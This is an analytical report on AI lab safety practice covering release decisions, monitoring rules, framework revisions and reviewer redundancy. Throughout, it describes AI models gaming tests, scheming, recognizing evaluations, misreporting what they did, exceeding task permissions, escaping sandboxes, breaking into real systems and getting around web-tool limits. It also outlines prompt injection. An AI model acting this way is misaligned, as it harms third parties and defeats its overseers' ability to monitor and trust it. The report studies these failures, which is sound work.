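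OpenAI now requires a model's reasoning to be monitored whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor flags something worrying, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a system that would automatically end an evaluation if nobody responds.

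The 30-minute rule reverses the burden of proof. On June 27, responders let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false, which they could not have done because agents were communicating and probing the network. A similar rule would have helped Thiokol's engineers, whose managers expected them to prove that Challenger was unsafe.

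How well the rule works will depend on which alerts OpenAI classes as severe and whether responders feel free to pause a run when a release is due. OpenAI wrote its list of behaviors after studying this incident, so the list closely fits the June alert. The company acknowledges that future incidents may not resemble this one.

Staff also need to know what is running before they can stop it. By July 23, staff had reported that all work using the family of research models behind the attack had been shut down. But they later found another version from the same family and shut it down on July 29.

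## Which AI models were released despite internal warnings, and which were held back?

When a lab pauses a test, it loses computing time and its research slows. If it holds back a finished model, it can also lose customers, and it often misses a date that other teams have planned around. A few decisions about whether to release a model have become public, mostly because employees talked to reporters or the lab described its own choice. The warnings in these cases were about dangers someone had seen or checks that hadn't been finished.

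### Four releases that went ahead

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4, then unreleased, on Bing users in India. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board to review models before release. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet summarizing an investigation by The New Yorker, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Tasha McCauley, then on OpenAI's board, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it. OpenAI's lead counsel disputes the allegations, according to Windows Central. Microsoft first told The New York Times that the test had not used GPT-4, but later confirmed that it had.

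Nobody has reported a deadline for the India test, though Microsoft was preparing to launch a new Bing in February 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo told the Times that the safety board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop a wider release. Soon after the launch, Bing's chatbot told a Times reporter to leave his wife, and Microsoft limited conversation length. If Kokotajlo is right, the board's approval had become optional in practice, although nobody had changed the rule.

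Google was under more obvious pressure. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Neuron Makers' *Code Red* quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying of Google at the Bing launch that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Google released its chatbot, Bard, in March 2023. Bloomberg reported the following month that employees who tried Bard before the launch had called it "a pathological liar", and that one had begged the company not to release it. One tester found that its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash, and another thought its answers about scuba diving could kill someone.

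Google's reviewers also concluded in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready. Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, who led their group, overruled the evaluation. Gennai said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch. Google kept Bard on the market and later renamed it Gemini. By Gennai's account, the warning reached the people who made the decision, so this was not structural secrecy. But calling the launch an experiment lowered the standard Bard had to meet.

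OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, amid complaints that staff had too little time to look for dangers. The Washington Post reported, in an article republished by the Sun Journal, that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet the launch date. One employee said that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. A representative of the preparedness team replied that the team had the full support of top executives. He had seen in April that time would be short, and had agreed with the company's leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier version, which the team had already tested, if the tests found anything alarming. OpenAI denied cutting corners and launched the newer version on schedule.

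Testing time seems to have kept shrinking. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* summarizes a Financial Times report from April 2025 that evaluators sometimes had less than a week to test a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. The word "reckless" came from a tester who was working on the models at the time. OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That is plausible for dangers people already know how to test for, but automation helps less with a flaw nobody has thought of. If testers working at a steady pace had an even chance of finding such a flaw in six months, they would have about a 3% chance of finding it in a week.

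In 2024 the preparedness representative told the Post that the compressed schedule was not the best way to do things. If the Financial Times is right, a similar schedule had become ordinary within a year. This is what normalization of deviance would look like from outside, but no public document shows OpenAI officially accepting shorter tests because earlier ones had gone well.

### "Slightly off"

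On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In an account of the decision published the next week, OpenAI said the update had done well in automated evaluations and in A/B tests, which compared the reactions of a small number of users trying the new version with those of people using the old one. But some expert testers had reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and none of them had explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI staff had discussed that risk for some time but had not built an evaluation for it into the release process.

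According to its own account, quoted in ISPR's *Perils of presence*, OpenAI then had to decide whether to withhold the update because of the testers' impressions alone, despite good results. OpenAI launched it and later called this the wrong decision. No public account mentions a deadline. Staff changed the model's instructions within two days as a stopgap and began withdrawing the update on the third day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

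The programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the numbers over the testers' "vibe checks" (Willison (2025)). The numbers were also the wrong kind of evidence for this flaw. People tend to like being flattered, so the problem the testers had partly noticed could improve a version's results in an A/B test.

Roger Boisjoly also could not quantify his concerns on the night before Challenger's launch. OpenAI responded better than NASA had after its early flights with burned seals. It promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the metrics looked good. OpenAI overrode one warning, then learned from the mistake and adopted a stricter rule, so this case does not meet the conditions for normalized deviance.

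### Models that labs changed or restricted

A month later, on May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, had advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version, even internally, because it schemed so readily. In some tests, that version tried to write self-spreading programs or forge legal documents. Anthropic disclosed the advice in its system card, the report on a model's tests that labs often publish at launch. The released model was a later version, and Anthropic said it had fixed a flaw in the early version's training. Apollo acknowledged that many of its scenarios were extreme and that the model's schemes would probably have failed in practice.

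Apollo had no power to block the release, but it tested the model early enough for Anthropic to change it. No deadline for that release is public. If Apollo had reported the same result just before a launch, Anthropic would have had to choose between releasing the model with a known problem and delaying it.

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations, mainly for defensive security work, because its own tests had shown that the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. There is no public account of staff disagreeing about this or of Anthropic giving up a general release date. Restricting access was cheaper than shelving the model, since Anthropic could still work with paying partners.

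In March 2026, OpenAI indefinitely postponed its plans to allow erotica on ChatGPT, which a safety executive had opposed before her dismissal, according to The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026). Altman had originally planned to introduce the feature in December 2025. Its age checks made too many errors, and advisers had warned that it could become a "suicide coach". OpenAI postponed the feature partly because of these problems and partly because it was moving away from consumer projects.

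### Two Astra models

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was slowing the release of Astra, which it thought might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused internal work that did not meet its stricter security requirements.

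In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes "great cost and delays" to its research and estimates that the new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. Anthropic had said days earlier that its own safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. By delaying, OpenAI therefore risked losing ground to its main competitor ahead of its share sale.

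OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. Organizations in a restricted program got it first, and paying customers were to follow within days. Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the model's most powerful hacking capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI had delayed the model and added safeguards, but the finding that caused the delay still stood when the model came out.

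OpenAI went further in its next decision, dropping a planned October release of a more capable model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Zeff (2026) reported on September 28, in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, that the decision came after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that compared with its predecessor, the model was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and more likely to push on with a task without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

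These faults were closely related to the persistence that made the model useful, because a model that keeps looking for another way to finish a task will sometimes find one that its user would have forbidden. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and that Jain said OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior.

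The timing was bad for business because OpenAI's annual developer event was the next day. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) notes that some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI said it would keep the underlying model and build later versions on it, so news reports calling this a delay and those calling it a cancellation were both partly right. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*.

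It is unclear whether the previous model, which Jain used for comparison, was itself a sound standard. On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. In simulations, that model had carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson reports that it created fake identities to deceive software developers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

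If GPT-6 Astra was worse than its predecessors in this respect, a standard of "no worse than the last model" could have drifted. OpenAI may also have applied a fixed limit, since Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company has not published a score showing where that bar was.

### What separated the two groups?

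| Product | Case for waiting | Known time pressure | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Released** | | | |
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | The joint board had not approved it | None reported | Microsoft |
| Bard, 2023 | Testers' examples and a risk evaluation | ChatGPT's head start | Google's senior leaders |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Only a week for testing | A fixed launch date | OpenAI's leaders |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Testers' impressions | None reported | OpenAI |
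| **Changed, restricted or held** | | | |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | An outside evaluator's tests | None reported | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Tests of hacking ability | None reported | Anthropic |
| ChatGPT erotica, 2026 | Age-check errors and advisers' warnings | An earlier target, already missed | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Tests that could not rule out Critical ability | Competition with Anthropic | OpenAI |
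| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Two measured regressions | An October target | OpenAI |

Labs had test results in every case where they changed course, while the warnings before releases that went ahead mostly rested on impressions, examples or a complaint about the process. Even if labs were simply acting on the better evidence, a lab that stops only for test results will tend to miss new dangers or find them after release. Someone may notice a danger before anyone has built a test for it, as happened with the flattering version of GPT-4o. OpenAI promised in 2025 to act on qualitative evidence to fix this, but the two Astra decisions don't show whether the promise works, because staff had measurements both times.

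Deadlines only partly explain these decisions. Google and OpenAI released Bard and the first GPT-4o under time pressure, but OpenAI also gave up its October target for GPT-6.1 Astra. How much a company stands to lose by waiting may matter more than the date. OpenAI already had a strong model on sale when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, whereas Google had no public chatbot to compete with ChatGPT while it held back Bard. The fallback for GPT-4o in 2024 was sensible for this reason. With an older, tested version ready to launch, testers could have reported bad news without forcing OpenAI to cancel its event.

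As far as the public record shows, nobody who raised a warning could block the release alone. The joint safety board formally had that power in the India case, but Microsoft went ahead without it. Apollo and OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group could only advise. When executives accept a safety team's advice, outsiders cannot tell whether the team had a veto. Jain publicly explained the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, but it is not clear whether she made it or could have stopped the release if Altman had wanted to go ahead.

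Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to shelve the model but finds it "incredibly worrying" for a company to make such decisions alone. Jackson argues that rivals may not show the same restraint, and that a government should be able to assess a model before release. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the US administration has discussed reviewing powerful models before release. An outside veto would have mattered most for Bard, which the company's own reviewers had advised against releasing. It would have made little difference to the flattering GPT-4o unless the outside reviewers trusted the testers' impressions more than OpenAI did.

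All four releases that went ahead date from April 2025 or earlier, and all the decisions to change or hold something came later. Labs may have learned from their mistakes, but the models had also become more dangerous, and OpenAI was under intense scrutiny over Hugging Face by the time of the Astra decisions. Nine cases are too few to separate these explanations.

### Why these cases can't show how often labs override warnings

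Labs overrode the warning in four of these nine cases. We can infer almost nothing from this about how often labs override warnings in general, because these cases include only decisions that became public.

Employees have more reason to leak a warning if their managers ignored it. The India test came to light in 2024, when NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* noted that nine current and former OpenAI employees had gone public about what they called a culture of recklessness and secrecy. If Kokotajlo and the other eight had kept quiet, the test might still be unknown. Companies have more reason to announce that they acted responsibly. Jackson expects cynics to dismiss the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra as a ploy to stir up interest but doubts that it was one, partly because investors had been reacting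 badly to safety fears.

These two biases push in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is stronger. In the nine cases, the odds that a warning was overridden are 4 to 5. If overridden warnings are ten times as likely to become public as heeded ones, the true odds are a tenth of that, and about 7% of warnings were overridden. If heeded warnings are ten times as likely to become public, the true odds are ten times higher than observed, and the share is about 89%. Both estimates assume that the nine cases are otherwise typical, which is a generous assumption for such a small sample.

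The total also depends on how a list defines "held back" and "warning." GPT-6 Astra is listed as held back, although OpenAI released it within a month. A stricter list might leave out GPT-4o, because the complaint in 2024 was about rushed testing.

Bad outcomes also distort the sample because they make companies more likely to disclose testers' doubts. OpenAI described its testers' unease about the GPT-4o update because the update had failed in front of hundreds of millions of people. Testers may have said that other models felt slightly off before launches that went well, but a company has little reason to publish those remarks. Without them, nobody can tell how often such impressions are right, or how many good releases a lab would delay by always acting on them.

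Some labs have released models without publishing a safety report at the time. Elon Musk's company xAI did this with Grok 4 in July 2025. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival lab Anthropic, called this "reckless" and wondered which evaluations xAI had run (Fortune, 2025). xAI published a report the following month. Objections its staff may have raised before the launch would not appear in any of these figures.

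## Are AI labs accepting behavior that once would have stopped work?

Judging whether a lab's standards are slipping requires following the same misbehavior through several generations of models and comparing how labs first reacted with how they react now. Cheating on tests, recognizing when they are being tested, and going beyond what a task allows are all behaviors of models with enough of a public history to attempt this comparison.

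### Cheating

In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game by going in circles and hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. They wrote that such behavior violated the basic engineering principle that systems should be reliable and predictable. Researchers call this behavior reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task.

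By 2025 labs were reporting on cheating model by model. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), staff noticed only late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, tended to cheat. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for its next models included tests for reward hacking. When Anthropic (2025) argued that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of sabotage, it left "test-hardcoding" out of scope. This is when a model writes the expected answers into a program so that the program passes its tests without working.

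The exclusion made sense if cheating was separate from more serious misbehavior, but Anthropic's own research soon linked the two. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a paper from that November on a model trained in real coding environments. The model began hiding its intentions and sabotaging safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do either.

In 2026 Anthropic twice stopped work because of cheating. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began leaving notes for "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. The model was also adding excessive caveats to collect a reward meant to encourage honesty. By spring, staff were building training environments, the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, faster than they could check them. In April Anthropic froze changes to these environments for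 about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as cheating and broken tasks, and reinstated each one only after fixing it.

A lab that had come to accept cheating would probably not have done this. But Anthropic also admits that human reviewers dismissed some automated warnings about flawed environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in training for longer. Reviewers can easily fall into this habit. Suppose that 10% of environments are flawed, and that a monitor flags 80% of the flawed ones and 20% of the sound ones. About 69% of its warnings would then be false, and a reviewer who dismissed every one would usually be right. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning.

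Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed environments to see what effect they could have. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. None of the public models Anthropic tested in the same hacking simulations behaved as badly. The experiment doesn't show how much harm a few flawed environments do among thousands of sound ones, which is closer to what the reviewers faced.

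### Recognizing a test

In March 2024 Alex Albert, who worked at Anthropic, reported that during a test of recall from long documents, Claude 3 Opus generated a comment that an out-of-place sentence about pizza toppings might be there to check whether it was paying attention. Albert said the industry needed more realistic tests.

The problem has persisted. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized tests of its behavior, and a year later the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had similar trouble with GPT-6 Astra. Suppose a model recognizes 80% of its tests and always behaves well in those. If it misbehaves in 1% of all test runs, it misbehaves in 5% of the runs it takes to be real.

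No lab appears to have published a limit on how often a model can recognize that it is being tested before a good result stops counting. Without an earlier standard, nobody can show that a lab has relaxed one, so this anomaly can't meet the five conditions for normalized deviance. People at the labs may still have got used to something that would have alarmed them in 2024.

The opposite mistake was also dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude broke into real organizations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. When Claude found evidence that the systems were real, it may have interpreted that evidence in a way that let it keep believing it was in a simulation.

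Claude Mythos 5's belief that the systems weren't real only partly explains the attack. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that they were real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked. Anthropic now asks testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false.

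### Agents that go out of bounds

In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which models from several labs used blackmail in fictional office scenarios. It said at the time that it had seen no evidence of such behavior in real use, and it has since reported substantial progress on those tests. But in 2026 agents began causing trouble outside simulations, and the attack on Hugging Face was one example.

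| Disclosed in 2026 | What the agents did | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| July 30 | Claude models broke into three organizations' systems during hacking tests | Anthropic paused such tests, then required sealed sandboxes by default and live monitoring |
| August 4 | Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of an AISI test | AISI stopped giving models internet access as standard |
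| September 9 | A Claude model had also broken into a system in January | Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe |
| Late September | OpenAI agents escaped another sandbox | OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months |
| October 9 | Claude got around restrictions on real websites | Anthropic cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations |

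The January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, partly because Anthropic's first search had missed some of the transcripts. Staff can't accept behavior they haven't seen, so this was a failure of monitoring rather than normalization. All four break-ins happened in tests built by the same partner. Anthropic had started a company-wide security effort in April, but acknowledges that it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders.

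AISI's case was different because its staff had deliberately connected the model to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that this was standard in AISI's hacking tests at the time. Commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation, because a government institute with no product to sell had also adopted a risky practice. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in about one run in five, though with only 43 runs the underlying rate could plausibly be from 11% to 35%.

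The October disclosures involved more ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and accessing data that required a fee or an access token. Claude also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, adds that one agent sent Philadelphia police false information about a murder, and that OpenAI's agents had worked together to break into websites, including some run by the Australian government.

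Anthropic writes that these cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. That is probably true, but a case can be much less severe than a break-in and still be serious. NASA's reviewers made a similar comparison when they judged new damage to the booster seals against damage they had already accepted. NASA then launched, whereas Anthropic took a capability away from its own testers.

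The October cases also weaken Anthropic's view in September that the misbehavior in the break-ins was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. In the October cases, Anthropic reported milder misbehavior by agents that were mostly looking things up. According to Сизов, Anthropic said its alignment training was not yet good enough for skills such as searching and using a computer, which are central to the agents it sells. The suspension covers evaluations but does not extend to customer use.

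According to Europa Press's *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), the suspension will last until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restart. A measurable condition would be stronger, because people under pressure can convince themselves that they have control.

### Are the safeguards off inside the labs?

On September 29, 2026, Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that models inside labs often haven't gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He called this "potentially a factor" in recent incidents but didn't name any, according to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026). The day before, Chan had published a paper on AI that speeds up its own development. His coauthors included OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic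 cofounder.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both admitted part of the charge. OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic said its models had run without the monitoring and filters it uses on public versions. Testers routinely remove filters for hacking tests, but they could have left the monitoring on. Anthropic had checked some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward.

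The charge was probably more accurate in July than when Chan made it, because by the end of August Anthropic had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection. Written rules still cover internal use less fully than public release. OpenAI applies the risk process in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to models it has released, but it applies the process to internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that those models get around oversight.

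### "It worked last time"

In December 2025, before any of these incidents, the security researcher Johann Rehberger criticized AI companies more broadly in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He argued, as quoted by Willison, that companies become less careful or skip human oversight because "it worked last time", and so mistake "the absence of a successful attack" for good security. His main concern was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read. No current model reliably ignores such instructions, yet companies let agents act on what they read.

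The statistical part of this argument is sound. If an agent completes 1,000 tasks without causing harm, the 95% upper confidence bound on its harm rate is still about 0.3%. At that rate, a company running 10,000 such tasks a day would average about 30 harmful ones. This estimate assumes that the new tasks resemble the first 1,000, but an attacker will look for tasks that don't.

Rehberger's argument has held up less well for the frontier labs. They tightened their rules in 2026 after incidents that mostly did limited harm, rather than taking the limited harm as reassurance. Those incidents involved no outside attacker, so they don't directly test Rehberger's warning, which may apply better to the many businesses that install agents and have no safety team. Rehberger also uses "normalization" more loosely than Vaughan does, because he judges companies against the general security principle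 that nobody should trust unchecked output, not against rules of their own that they relaxed.

### What happened to the written rules

| Revision | Before | After | Lab's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release only if the risk left after safeguards is "medium" or lower | Release once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | A sharper focus on the gravest risks |
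| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No threshold for manipulation | A threshold for models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" | Its research on manipulation |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | "Temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind | No promise to pause alone | Competition and a lack of regulation |

Both versions of OpenAI's threshold allow the company to release a dangerous model with good enough safeguards, so the new one is a smaller change than it looks. Other parts of the revision matter more. Fortune (2025) reports criticism that testing for disinformation had become voluntary. OpenAI said it would handle that risk through its usage rules instead. It also added the clause about rivals' releases, under which it must "rigorously confirm" that the risk landscape has changed before it lowers its own requirements.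 The same revision introduced Safeguards Reports, which made OpenAI stricter about evidence.

Even if OpenAI follows it honestly, the clause permits increases in risk too small to count as meaningful. These add up if each review starts from the level that the last one accepted. Ten adjustments that each raised the risk by 5% would together raise it by 63%.

Google DeepMind added a formal threshold for manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped its own. It also extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. But in the February 2025 version of its safety framework, the company had warned that whether it followed its own protocols might depend on other companies adopting similar ones.

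Anthropic made the most dramatic change. Its first policy, from 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time, and PC Gamer quotes the old wording. Anthropic had sometimes applied the policy cautiously. In May 2025, for example, it turned on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model needed them.

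Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the promise to pause. Moon (2026) summarizes the replacement as a commitment to match competitors' safety efforts. Moon also quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new version also has stricter parts, including sections on regular risk reports and outside review of them.

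### Learning, normalization or a bargain?

Barkett and colleagues would judge these revisions by whether they followed safety information or competitors' moves, and would expect normalization to entrench clauses about competitors. By that test, the labs are both learning and normalizing deviance. They cited rivals when they loosened rules about stopping, but cited research or something that had gone wrong when they tightened rules, as with DeepMind's manipulation threshold, the April freeze on training environments and the new limits on internet access. By February 2026, all three companies had added clauses about competitors to their safety rules.

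A lab's stated reasons for changing its rules are imperfect evidence, because any company would like its stricter rules to look like the result of careful study. An admission that competition drove a change is more believable because it is less flattering.

But a lab can tie a rule to what its competitors do without coming to see the danger as normal. Anthropic justified version 3.0 by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It didn't argue that powerful models had proved safe; it made a public calculation about competitors, which it would call a moral one. The reasoning is plausible for a single lab, but every rival can use it too, and it could justify dropping almost any precaution that slows a company down. To address this, Anthropic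 says it wants governments and companies to agree as soon as possible on a verifiable way to slow down together.

The promise to pause might have mattered soon after Anthropic dropped it. About six weeks later, in early April, its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defenses. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off training, and paused most new product features. No rule forced it to do so. The old policy might not have required more, because the promise concerned specific safeguards for specific levels of capability. But outsiders could have asked whether Anthropic had met its own condition for stopping. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI have slowed or paused some work, "but neither is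 stopping."

Barkett and colleagues suggest applying their test to safety frameworks and the documents published with each model. Looking only at those would make the labs seem worse than they are, because most of the tightening in 2026 was in working rules for sandboxes, monitors and training environments. Those rules are also easier to drop quietly. Anthropic's safety policy has a changelog, which listed nine versions by July 8, 2026, while its working rules mostly appear in blog posts after something has gone wrong. The suspension of live internet access will be a useful case because Anthropic has said publicly that it is in force. The company will have learned something if it restores access after showing that its monitors catch agents that go out of bounds, but it would be acting much more like NASA if it restored access because the tests were inconvenient without it and nothing bad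 had happened lately.

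## Do auditors and reviewers catch what developers miss?

Anthropic's own staff will decide when its agents are under enough control to go back online during tests. An outsider might judge this better because they have no launch date to meet and haven't spent months getting used to the problem. This outsider would be a gatekeeper, meaning a reviewer, auditor, rater or regulator whose approval other people rely on. Organizations often use several gatekeepers so that each can catch what the others miss.

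But a reviewer may check less carefully because a colleague has already looked. Reviewers may also all miss the same fault because they rely on the same file from the developer. A reviewer paid by the developer may hesitate to report a problem for fear of losing the next contract.

### Ten reviewers with one blind spot

If three reviewers each miss 10% of a product's faults and their misses are independent, all three will miss 0.1% of the faults (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if a fifth of each reviewer's misses have a shared cause, such as a test result that the developer left out of the file, all three will miss those faults, which make up 2% of the total. Their other misses rarely coincide and add only about 0.05 percentage points, so all three miss about 2% of faults, twenty times as many as when their misses were independent.

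This is common-cause failure, in which several checks fail together because they share a weakness. Adding reviewers barely helps, since even ten would let 2% of faults through. Halving the shared portion of the misses would cut the share of faults that get past three reviewers to about 1.1%. A lab would gain more by letting one reviewer run new tests than by asking seven more people to read the same file.

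A lab can look for shared blind spots by planting known faults and checking whether two reviewers miss the same ones. If the reviewers are independent, the second should miss about 10% of the faults the first missed. In the example with a shared cause, the second would miss about 27% of them.

### Can extra guards make a nuclear plant less safe?

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials rushed to add guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could increase the danger. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) summarizes his reasons. Extra guards may share a weakness, much as a DC-10 airliner lost all its backup hydraulic lines when an accident destroyed the part that held them. Each guard may also make less effort because others are on duty. People who feel better protected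 may take bigger risks, which Sagan called overcompensation.

Norman's example of reduced effort is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft. Norman suspects that the fault got through partly because there were so many reviewers, and thinks fewer would have had a better chance of catching it. That may be right, but if all of them relied on the same flawed drawings, that would explain the miss just as well, and having fewer reviewers would not have helped.

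How much harm extra guards do depends on how quickly each guard's effort falls as more are added. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) examines a model in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn thinks it more plausible that each addition lowers everyone's effectiveness by a fixed proportion. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds, assuming the guards' outcomes are independent.

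| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's model, adding a third guard makes the plant slightly less safe, and six guards are useless. With a 5% cut, more guards keep helping. Bunn found no public data showing which case is closest to reality, and notes that Sagan never recommended against hiring more guards. Mock attacks could supply some of the data, though guards who know they are being tested may work harder than usual.

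A larger group may also make each member more willing to act. Bunn notes that some guards at American plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to lose, and that a larger force might give them a reason to stay and fight. Similarly, a lone safety reviewer who expects to lose every argument about a release may stop objecting, but might speak up if four colleagues could help make the case.

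### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model. The MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down in certain conditions. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training for pilots who already flew older 737s.

MCAS became much more powerful during development. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, it could at first move the horizontal stabilizer, the tail surface that tips the plane up or down, by at most 0.6 degrees. It was meant to activate only at higher speeds and in conditions that airline flights rarely meet. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the plane handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, managers approved a version that also worked at those speeds. This version could move the stabilizer 2.5 degrees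 and could do so repeatedly. On any flight, MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the plane meets the air.

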